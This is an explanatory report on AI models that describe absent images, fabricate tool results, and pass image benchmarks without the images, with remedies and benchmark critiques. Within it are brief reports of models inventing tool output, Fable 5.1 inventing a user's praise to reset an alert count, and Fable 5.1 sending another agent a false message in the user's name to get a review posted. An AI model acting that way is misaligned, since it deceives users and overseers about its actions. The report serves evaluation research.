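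This test avoids most of the labelling problems of CHAIR and POPE. No visual detail in the reply can have any support when there is no image, so graders don't have to decide whether parsley in a picture counts as broccoli. They only have to judge whether the reply acknowledges that the image is missing. The same test works for a spreadsheet that the user forgot to attach or a database that the model can't reach. Some researchers send a black rectangle or the wrong picture instead, which is a slightly different test because the model then has an image it could describe.

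### OpenAI's missing charts and broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a test using CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. OpenAI removed all the images and measured the share of responses it classed as deceptive. It ran similar tests with broken browsing tools and with coding tasks that contained an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access. The card's table compares o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

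| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without the images | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI changed what training rewarded between the two models. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI switched off the tools or made them return error codes. In others, it deleted something important from the user's request, because earlier models had invented answers to questions about missing images. This training changes the incentive to guess, since it rewards an admission that most benchmarks do not.

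The tests closely resemble the training, so the large improvements may not extend to every kind of missing information. AbstentionBench, which OpenAI also used, covers a wider range of questions that a model should decline to answer. gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of those questions, compared with 44% for o3. The two models also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new tasks.

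### Two hundred questions about nothing

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) introduced the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image nobody supplied and expresses no doubt. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and birds to circuit diagrams and handwriting. They sent the questions without further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image." to questions that could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

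All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. The models often invented specific details. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 identified kidney and mentioned its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle and described branching fibres. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people.

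GPT-5 judged the replies from their text alone, and counted a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any uncertainty. It didn't check whether the reply described an image. A refusal to give medical advice would therefore count as a mirage if it never mentioned the missing scan, while a detailed description of an invented scan might not if it included the word "probably". The rates are best read as the share of replies that failed to signal a problem. With 200 questions, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

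Instructions that developers commonly use in tests of image understanding made mirages more frequent. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements "on the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The instruction implies that visual evidence exists, and this apparently influenced the models more than the absence of any image.

The models reported the missing image more often in their chat interfaces than when a program called them directly. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the interfaces contain safeguards. But adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" made mirages return at similar rates in the chat interfaces.

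OpenAI's 9% for gpt-5-thinking is far below the rates above 60% on Phantom-0, but the tests differed. OpenAI used CharXiv, which concerns only charts, and counted responses that it classed as deceptive. Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that expressed no doubt, and they tested versions of the GPT models that did little or no reasoning. A low rate on one set of missing images is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice missing images in general.

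### Diagnoses without a scan

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, without attaching any of the images. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. The most frequent single answers included "normal" and no diagnosis, a category that included replies noting the missing image. But diseases taken together were considerably more common than either. Heart attacks that need immediate treatment, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most frequent diagnoses.

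Each request began with the false statement that it had one attachment, so these runs don't measure how often the model would detect a failed upload without that statement. Relying on it is the same kind of mistake as accepting a user's false claim about a trumpet. The same situation can arise in practice, because software that passes images to a model can record an attachment and then lose the file.

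The tendency to report serious disease may come partly from the request. People who ask for a "final diagnosis" usually have some reason to suspect an illness, and doctors seldom order a pathology slide for a healthy patient. Asking only for a description of the same missing scans would help show how much the wording contributed. Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. When asked on Phantom-0 about abnormal findings on a chest X-ray that did not exist, GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard format, describing clear lungs, a normal heart and no acute abnormality.

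### Missing tools and missing attachments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sets of 500 prompts that the company uses to test for what it calls input hallucination. Prompts in one set ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. Prompts in the other set lack necessary context. They may name an attachment that isn't there, contain an unfilled template slot or refer to an earlier conversation that never took place.

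The typical failure of earlier Claude models was to invent tool output. A model normally requests a command by writing a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format, and the software that runs the command inserts the result into the same text. If no tool is connected and nothing interrupts the model, it can write the call and then a plausible result. Earlier Claude models often did this, as if a shell or a database had responded. Mythos Preview consistently stated that it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command that users could run themselves.

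*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that transcribes Anthropic's charts of the scores, reports that Mythos Preview avoided hallucination on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts. The rate was 61.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On missing context, Mythos Preview scored 93.8%, and the best earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80.8%.

The very low score for Opus 4.6 is misleading because Anthropic chose prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. Opus 4.5's score may also be affected to some extent, since closely related models probably fail on similar prompts. The rise from 26% to 85% therefore overstates the improvement, but a model that scores 85% still invents output for about 15% of these prompts.

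Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on missing tools and 91.8% on missing context, according to the news article *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). The article then calls these hallucination rates of around 90%, which reverses their meaning. The two-point difference from Mythos Preview on missing context is about ten prompts and could easily be due to chance.

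Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the model did best of all on missing tools and slightly worse than Opus 4.7 on missing context, with overlapping margins of error. Progress on missing context seems to have stalled in the low nineties, at least on these prompts. Models can also invent results when they have a working tool. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects users' bug reports about Anthropic's coding agent, including one in which the model invented results after some of a group of simultaneous tool calls were cancelled, though such reports don't show how often this happens.

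The series is hard to continue with later cards. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no separate section on the test. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and the general-access version, Fable 5.1, instead includes input hallucination in a broad audit. Another model plays the user and simulates tools in about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scores each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The audit counts invented or seriously misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier user messages as input hallucination. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than previous models.

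The audit scores can't be compared directly with the earlier percentages, because they are averages over thousands of sessions, many of which give a model little opportunity to invent an input. They are useful mainly for ranking models. The judge, Claude Mythos 5, is also from the same family as the model it judged, though it judged the earlier models too.

Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model very occasionally invented messages from people. In one case, the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reset the count after claiming that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!" Anthropic saw erratic behaviour of this kind in less than 0.001% of monitored outputs.

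### Why training allows it

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to how developers train models on images. Ordinary training gives the model an image *v* and a question *q*, and adjusts it to assign a high probability to the correct answer *a* by minimising the loss, which is the average of −log P(*a* | *q*, *v*).

Suppose one model uses the image as well as possible, and another ignores it and predicts the answer as well as possible from the question alone. The difference between their losses is

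H(*a* | *q*) − H(*a* | *q*, *v*) = I(*a*; *v* | *q*).

H(*a* | *q*) is the uncertainty about the answer when only the question is known, and H(*a* | *q*, *v*) is the uncertainty when the image is known too. The difference, the conditional mutual information, is how much information the image adds about the answer. If the question already makes the answer predictable, a model can predict it almost as well without the image.

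For example, suppose a model must say whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the image always settles the question. A model that uses the image perfectly has a loss of 0. If half of the X-rays in training show a fracture, the lowest possible loss for a model that ignores the image is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). That loss falls to 0.33 if 10% show a fracture and to 0.06 if only 1% do, so in the last case training does very little to make the model use the image.

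The other part of the explanation is that ordinary training data contain no absent or mismatched images. The loss never depends on what the model does without an image, so training neither rewards it for declining nor punishes it for answering. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it filled the gap with the images that usually accompany the question:

P(*a* | *q*, no image) ≈ the average of P(*a* | *q*, *v*) over the images *v* that are likely given *q*.

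If half of the ECGs in the training data that come with requests for a diagnosis show heart attacks, a model that works this way will often report a heart attack when it is given no ECG. People tend to publish scans that show something remarkable, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses were skewed towards disease.

The calculation about the loss is sound, but it shows only that ignoring images would often raise the loss only slightly, not that models do ignore them. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, access to the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. In the domains with large gains, a model that ignored the image would have a much higher loss. The suggestion about filling the gap is stated as an assumption. The premise about training data does not hold for every model, since OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with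 missing content.

### Training models to decline

If models answer without valid images because their training never covered such cases, adding those cases should help. Ahmed and colleagues propose a remedy called TIDE, which shows the model each question four times, each time with a different image: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same general kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong one from a different domain. The model is trained to give the usual answer when the image is correct and to decline to answer in the other three cases.

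Before this, a preparatory stage trains the connection between the encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. The theory behind it uses the advantage that an image gives to the correct answer:

A(*v*) = log P(*a* | *q*, *v*) − log P(*a* | *q*, no image).

The loss is −log of the ratio of exp A(correct image) to the sum of exp A over all candidate images. With five candidates, a model that ignores images gives each image the same advantage, so its loss is log 5 ≈ 1.61. If the correct image has an advantage of 3 and the others have 0, the loss falls to about 0.18, so ignoring the image is no longer nearly optimal.

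Ahmed and colleagues tested the full method on ten open models, some of them trained more than once, for a total of 15 trained versions. The test had 1,000 new questions, each with the same four kinds of image. The original models answered as if the image were valid for 45.0–88.2% of the black and wrong images, and the trained versions did so for 2.9–18.1%. A judge compared each reply with a caption of the image the model had received, so correctly describing the wrong picture did not count as an error. These rates therefore can't be compared directly with those on Phantom-0, where there was no picture. Checks against human labels suggest that the judge overestimated the rates, though it ranked the models correctly.

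To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections of examples, without the preparatory stage. The table shows the percentages of black and wrong images that the model treated as valid, and of correct images for which it wrongly declined to answer.

| Training examples | All invalid images | Black | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, other domain | Correct images declined |
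|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct images only | 96.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct and black images | 61.1 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds | 6.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

Further training on answerable questions alone more than doubled the mirage rate. This is the best evidence that models answer without valid images because training never shows them such cases. Learning to decline in one situation carried over poorly to others. A model that had learned to recognise black images still accepted nearly all wrong images, and training to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images did little to make models decline when the image was missing.

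The evidence is weaker for the other half of the explanation, that the loss barely penalises ignoring the image. The preparatory stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. That stage used a simpler comparison of questions and images than the theory does, but when Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with the theoretical version as a check, its mirage rate stayed near the original level. Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples of declining.

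However, the models also sometimes decline to answer when the image is fine. In four training runs with the full method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined for 3.5% to 25.0% of correct images, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most unnecessary refusals. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but declined for 44.3% of correct images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust this trade-off after training by making the model less likely to start a refusal.

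Wrong images of the same kind as the correct one remain the hardest case. A black image is easy to recognise without reading the question, but noticing that an X-ray belongs to the wrong patient requires comparing details. With the full method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still accepted 24.4% of such images, down from 37.5%. People found them difficult too, with two annotators disagreeing about 46 of 140 replies to them but only 13 of 140 replies to black images.

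Instructing the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when necessary cut its mirage rate to 7.0%, but it then declined to answer for 38.0% of the correct images. Without special training, the rate fell as model size increased, from 45.0% with 7 billion parameters to 38.6% with 32 billion and 28.1% with 72 billion.

### Checking the image before answering

A system can also check whether the image fits the question before it releases an answer. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, use a separate image encoder, a version of CLIP, for this. At each layer of the encoder, their method finds the ten image patches that best match the question and averages their similarity to it. For a suitable image, this similarity tends to rise in the later layers, as the encoder combines patches into recognisable objects. For a wrong or blank image, it rises less or varies erratically.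 The method combines four measurements into one score:

score = 0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late-layer similarity + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope,

where the gain is the difference between the later and earlier layers and the slope is the trend across all of them. The system refuses to answer if the score is too low.

Miah and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 19,004 combinations of images and questions. Without the check, the mirage rate, which is the share of all inputs where a model answered despite a blank or wrong image, was 57.3–75.0%. Only three quarters of the inputs had such an image, so the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions they should have declined. The score alone reduced the overall rate to 7.5%, which means that one in ten unsuitable images still got through. Adding further signals, including the model's own assessment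 of the image, lowered the rate to 5.9–7.2%.

Such a check can also reject suitable images. Using the score alone, the method correctly sorted 83.5% of inputs into suitable, wrong and blank. Mirages account for 7.5 of the remaining 16.5 percentage points. If the other 9 points were all suitable images that it rejected, they would make up 36% of the suitable images. The true share is probably lower, because the errors also include confusing wrong images with blank ones, which does no harm.

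Ahmed and colleagues tested several such checks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared them with training the model. The best check, based on the encoder SigLIP, let through as many mirages as one trained version of the model (6.0%) and rejected slightly fewer correct images. But the trained model correctly answered 45.4% of the questions that came with correct images, compared with 38.4% for the original model with the check, because a check can discard answers but not improve them.

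When no image has arrived, these methods may be unnecessary, because ordinary software can count attachments and stop a request that needs an image but has none. It is harder to recognise whether a request needs an image, and whether an attached file is the right one.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

Signals inside a model might reveal that it is relying on an imagined picture even when a real one is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for such signals in open models. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and as normal if the model without the image said it couldn't answer. They set aside the unclear cases.

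They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two kinds using the model's internal activations. To stop the probes from relying on differences in topic, they reworded each question four times and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another a normal one. Standard probes on the main activations of the two models studied in most detail were right 57–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between two matched examples reached 71–97%, but a deployed system has no matched example to compare with the answer it is judging.

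The labels are a more serious limitation. An answer can be the same with and without an image because the image supports the model's default answer. If a model reports no pneumonia both for a missing X-ray and for a real X-ray of healthy lungs, the procedure would label the second answer mirage-like even if it came from a careful reading. The probes may therefore partly detect typical answers, whether or not the model used the image.

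Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. In some cases the model answers from clues in the text, and in others it forms something like an internal picture and answers from that. The probes worked best on radiology questions that give few clues in the text, which fits this idea. The researchers found no usable signal in the image encoder or in the network that connects it to the language model, so any internal picture seems to arise within the language model. They present the distinction as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested it by changing the activations and checking whether the mirage disappears.

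### Hallucination, separate failure or deception

Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage is not a hallucination. In their view, a model that hallucinates adds unsupported details to a real image, whereas a model with a mirage is wrong about the whole situation. They also point out that a mirage need not be false, since models answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images. But this distinguishes mirages from hallucinations only if hallucinations must be false. This report defines hallucinations as unsupported claims, whether or not they are true, which makes a mirage an extreme case of invention. A description of a missing X-ray is therefore a hallucination even if it happens to be correct, and so is invented tool output.

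There are still good reasons to treat it as a distinct kind. Training against one problem does not necessarily fix the other. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on an existing collection of examples that reject claims about absent objects in real images, its mirage rate on black and wrong images rose to 73.9%. The error can also be harder to catch when the input is missing. Someone who has a photograph can compare it with the description, but a colleague who receives only the description of a missing scan has no sign that the scan was missing. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 uses a different division, grouping missing tools and attachments under "situational hallucinations", errors about the model's own circumstances, which it separates from errors about the world.

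OpenAI calls a response deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, whether or not the model intended to mislead. The label fits the broken-tool test well, because a model that reports a web page's contents after its browser returned an error has misrepresented an action. It also fits a claim to have read a chart, if reading counts as an action. In ordinary use, though, deception means trying to make somebody believe something you think is false, and a confident answer about a missing image doesn't establish that. Mirages become more frequent when the text implies that an image is present, which suggests that many of them are mistakes about whether an image was supplied.

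The model's written reasoning can sometimes provide stronger evidence of whether it is deceiving or hallucinating. Anthropic describes a case in which a second agent refused to post a review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with a message that falsely claimed that the user had sent it and had written the review. Its reasoning had included the possibility that the new agent would treat such a message as the user's instruction. This is deception in the ordinary sense, at least to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what produced the action. A similar case would be a model that describes a chart even though its reasoning includes the fact that the chart is missing. If the reasoning already describes the missing chart's bars and axes, the error looks more like a hallucination. The 87% for o3 on CharXiv isn't enough by itself to distinguish deception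 from hallucination.

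## Does a correct answer show that the model used the image?

Models that answer questions about missing images are often right. This is a problem for image benchmarks, sets of questions about pictures with known answers, which developers use as their main evidence that a model understands images. The argument from a high score runs roughly like this:

1. The model answered most of the questions correctly when it had the images.
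2. It could not have answered nearly as many without them.
3. It therefore got its answers from the images.
4. A model that can do this on the benchmark can do it on other images of the same kind.

Researchers can test the second premise directly by running the benchmark again without the images. The result is the model's blind score.

### Earlier attempts to make the image necessary

Early datasets for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about images, contained many questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, according to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). For example, if the grass in most photographs is green, a model trained only on the questions and answers learns to say "green" when asked about the grass's color. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues responded with VQA v2, which matched questions with pairs of similar photographs with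 different answers, so the same answer couldn't be right for both.

MMStar (2024) instead removed candidate questions that language models could answer without the images. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) later tested three vision-language models on MMStar with and without images. The models did no better with the image on about 20% of the questions, but that share would have been 17.0% even if the answers they gave without images had been unrelated to the questions. The difference is only 3.2 points, so the filtering seems to have worked fairly well, at least for those three models.

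Other popular benchmarks depend much less on their images. In *MMGist* (2026), models given only the text averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions. Random guessing on four-option questions averages 25%.

*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) describes how questions can give away their answers. Biologists wrote 1,042 questions about microscope images, and a language model turned them into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored 93% on a first version without the images. The correct options were about twice as long as the wrong ones, and general knowledge of biology was enough to rule out many of the wrong ones. The team then had one model answer each question without the image and explain how, and another rewrite the question to block that strategy. On the final version, OpenAI's o1 scored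 52.8% with the images and 49.2% without. It scored 37.7% when given only the answer options, compared with 22.0% for random guessing.

### The mirage-score and a correction for luck

Asadi and colleagues tested four newer models on six benchmarks: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the benchmarks were medical. The prompts were the same with and without the images, so nothing told the models that an image was missing. The study defines

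mirage-score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

This ratio gives credit for luck. Suppose a model answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the images and flips a coin without them. Its blind score is 50%, so its mirage-score is 50/75 = 67%, although it knows nothing about the answers. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A better measure subtracts the score *c* that random guessing would give:

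chance-corrected retention = (accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*).

The coin-flipper now gets (50 − 50)/(75 − 50) = 0. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applied the correction to a small model on two benchmarks with similar plain ratios, 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse. The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. The correction doesn't remove every advantage of guessing, since a model can beat chance by always choosing the most common answer.

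For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to calculate the corrected version.

| Benchmark (chance) | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage-score | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (22%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 55% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |
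| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers the average of the nine scores from 63% to 46%, so much of the accuracy the models seemed to keep was luck. All nine blind scores are still well above chance. Even for the lowest, Gemini 3 Pro's on MicroVQA, the model answered 335 questions correctly, compared with about 229 expected from random guessing.

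Results on questions that require a written answer support the same conclusion, because a random guess is almost never right. On one set of these questions, *Same Reward, Different Skills* found that the open model Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy without the images, and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. By their own counts, this is wrong for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. Images added 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM, more than the model scored without them on each. Its low scores without images may partly reflect good behaviour, because a model that replies that the image is missing gets no point for the question. These scores therefore measure a model's willingness to answer as well as its ability to guess.

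### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

In a more extreme test, Asadi and colleagues took a language model that can't process images, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of four-option questions about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the frontier vision-language models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-rays showed, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

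The radiologists were three residents, doctors still in training, whom *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested on 200 cases. They scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Unlike the text-only model, they had not trained on 100,000 examples of the benchmark's questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of who would read an X-ray better. It also doesn't show that MedGemma, a medical model that scored 83.2% with the images, ignored them. But it does mean that beating the residents on ReXVQA is not, by itself, evidence that a model used the X-rays.

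The text-only model probably learned patterns in how the questions were written. GPT-4o wrote them from the radiologists' reports, so the way it composed right and wrong options is likely to be similar in the training and test questions. Over a third of the questions concern absent findings, and a model may often do well on these by choosing a rare disease. Consistent with this, Pal and colleagues found that the small model Phi-3.5 correctly answered 79.5% of the questions about absent findings but only 36.4% of those about present findings.

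### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which the image is also missing but the prompt doesn't say so. GPT-5.1 did worse in guess mode on all three benchmarks they tried. It did better in mirage mode in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the mode made no difference, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

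They suggest that the model works differently in the two modes, and that in mirage mode it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it deliberately guesses. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the added instruction also told the model to take its "best guess" and write down its reason, which may have led it to reason less carefully. Telling the model to work out the answer as carefully as possible without the image would help separate these explanations. Benchmark designers who rely on guess mode will probably miss some of the questions that models can answer from the text.

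### How B-Clean works

Asadi and colleagues propose a way to repair existing benchmarks, which they call B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without the images, in mirage mode.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training data, and remove the questions that it answers correctly too.
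4. Run all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

They tried it on three models, without the optional step. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after the cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions left | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
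| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

### Why B-Clean removes too much

Luck alone accounts for many of the removals, so they don't show that three quarters of these questions can be answered without their images. A random guesser misses a five-option question 80% of the time, and three independent guessers all miss it 0.8³ = 51% of the time. B-Clean would therefore remove 49% of the questions from a five-option benchmark even if the text gave nothing away. With four options, it would remove 58%. The rate also rises with the number of models, and with ten random guessers B-Clean would remove 89% of a five-option benchmark.

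If certain questions give away their answers, different models should tend to get the same ones right. On MicroVQA they hardly did. Had the three models' blind successes been unrelated to each other, B-Clean would have removed

1 − (1 − 0.438)(1 − 0.449)(1 − 0.321) = 79%

of the questions, and it actually removed 77%. There is thus little sign of a fixed set of compromised questions in MicroVQA, perhaps because its makers had already rewritten the questions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could answer blind. The models agreed more on the other two benchmarks, where unrelated successes would have removed 82% and 85%.

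The scores after cleaning are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is 37 correct answers out of 240, while random guessing would give about 48 to 53. Bad luck may explain some of the shortfall, but one would expect worse-than-chance scores because B-Clean keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 answered incorrectly without the image. Suppose the model learns nothing from the image, repeats its earlier wrong answer with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the other four options at random. Its accuracy is then (1 − *r*)/4. If *r* is 20%, the model scores 20%, which is chance, and if *r* is 40%, it scores 15%.

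The images did help GPT-5.1 on the full benchmark, where it answered about 641 questions correctly with them and 456 without. It therefore got at least 185 questions right only with the image, and the cleaned benchmark contains just 37 of them. B-Clean removed the other 148 or more because another model had answered them correctly without the image. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed at least 326 of at least 382 such questions. The cleaned benchmark therefore excludes most of the questions that these two models answered correctly only with the image.

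Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found similar problems in text-only benchmarks. They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy questions. This lowered all the models' scores, but the model used as the filter lost the most. The ranking of the models became unstable, and the remaining questions included a disproportionate number on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. B-Clean uses every model in the comparison as a filter, but a model that declines to answer without an image removes no questions, so it avoids the disadvantage.

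Asadi and colleagues report that B-Clean changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, only the second- and third-place models swapped places, and the new gap between them was about 5 questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and 10 out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after B-Clean.

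### What a correct blind answer implies

The nine blind scores in the first table exceed chance by 10 to 29 points, which casts doubt on the second premise. A high score on these benchmarks therefore overstates what the models get from the images. But adding the images raised scores by 17 to 40 points, so the models made some use of the images.

A correct blind answer to a single question doesn't show that the model ignored the image when it had one. Burgess and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the colour of grass. A model may guess "green" without the photograph but still use the photograph when it has it, and so answer "brown" if the grass is brown. They contrast this with "What colour is the green grass?", which can be answered without a picture. They also point out that blind scores give no information about the questions that models get wrong. Experts attributed half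 of the 30 wrong answers they examined from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to misreading the image, so those questions did test perception.

Asadi and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. They present B-Clean as a way to compare the models used in the cleaning, and warn against treating the resulting scores as absolute. They add that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is bad. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi calls AI models "very good at interpreting images".

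In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws the much stronger conclusion that many jobs requiring visual understanding, such as architect and film editor, are probably safe until developers find entirely new techniques. The study doesn't support this. If a model can pass a test without seeing the images, passing doesn't demonstrate visual skill, but that isn't evidence that models lack the skill. The models also do much better with images than without. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a more recent test, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with images and 54.3% without.

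Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that cleaning a benchmark by removing clues from the text does nothing about mirages in which a model answers from an internal picture. They had GPT-5-mini judge whether a person would need the image to answer each question. The tested models answered some questions in much the same way with and without the image, and GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of these on VQA-RAD, 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Designers therefore can't reliably predict how models will behave from human intuition about which questions need an image.

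### Better ways to test for use of the image

Paired images test more directly whether the image affects the answer. Suppose each yes-or-no question comes with two similar pictures, one for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no, and a model gets a point only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice and scores zero, while random guessing would average 25%. A model that detects the decisive detail in 60% of the pairs and gives the same answer to both pictures in the rest would get 80% of the individual pictures right, but only 60% of the pairs. VQA v2 used pairs for this reason, and pictures of five-legged dogs apply the same idea to facts that models have memorized. However, suitable pairs are hard to find or make, and each pair tests only the detail that changes.

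Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated questions, because public ones end up in training data. They found that Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that the model had learned something about these benchmarks. But keeping questions private is not enough if they follow the same patterns as public ones. The roughly 41,000 questions in ReXVQA's private test set do, which is presumably how the text-only model did so well on questions it had never seen.

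Designers can look for such patterns before they publish a benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a blind model on some of the test questions and checking how well it answers the others. This training raised a blind model's accuracy by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates. It helped little on MMMU, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly when blind. General knowledge probably explains more of that score than patterns in the questions.

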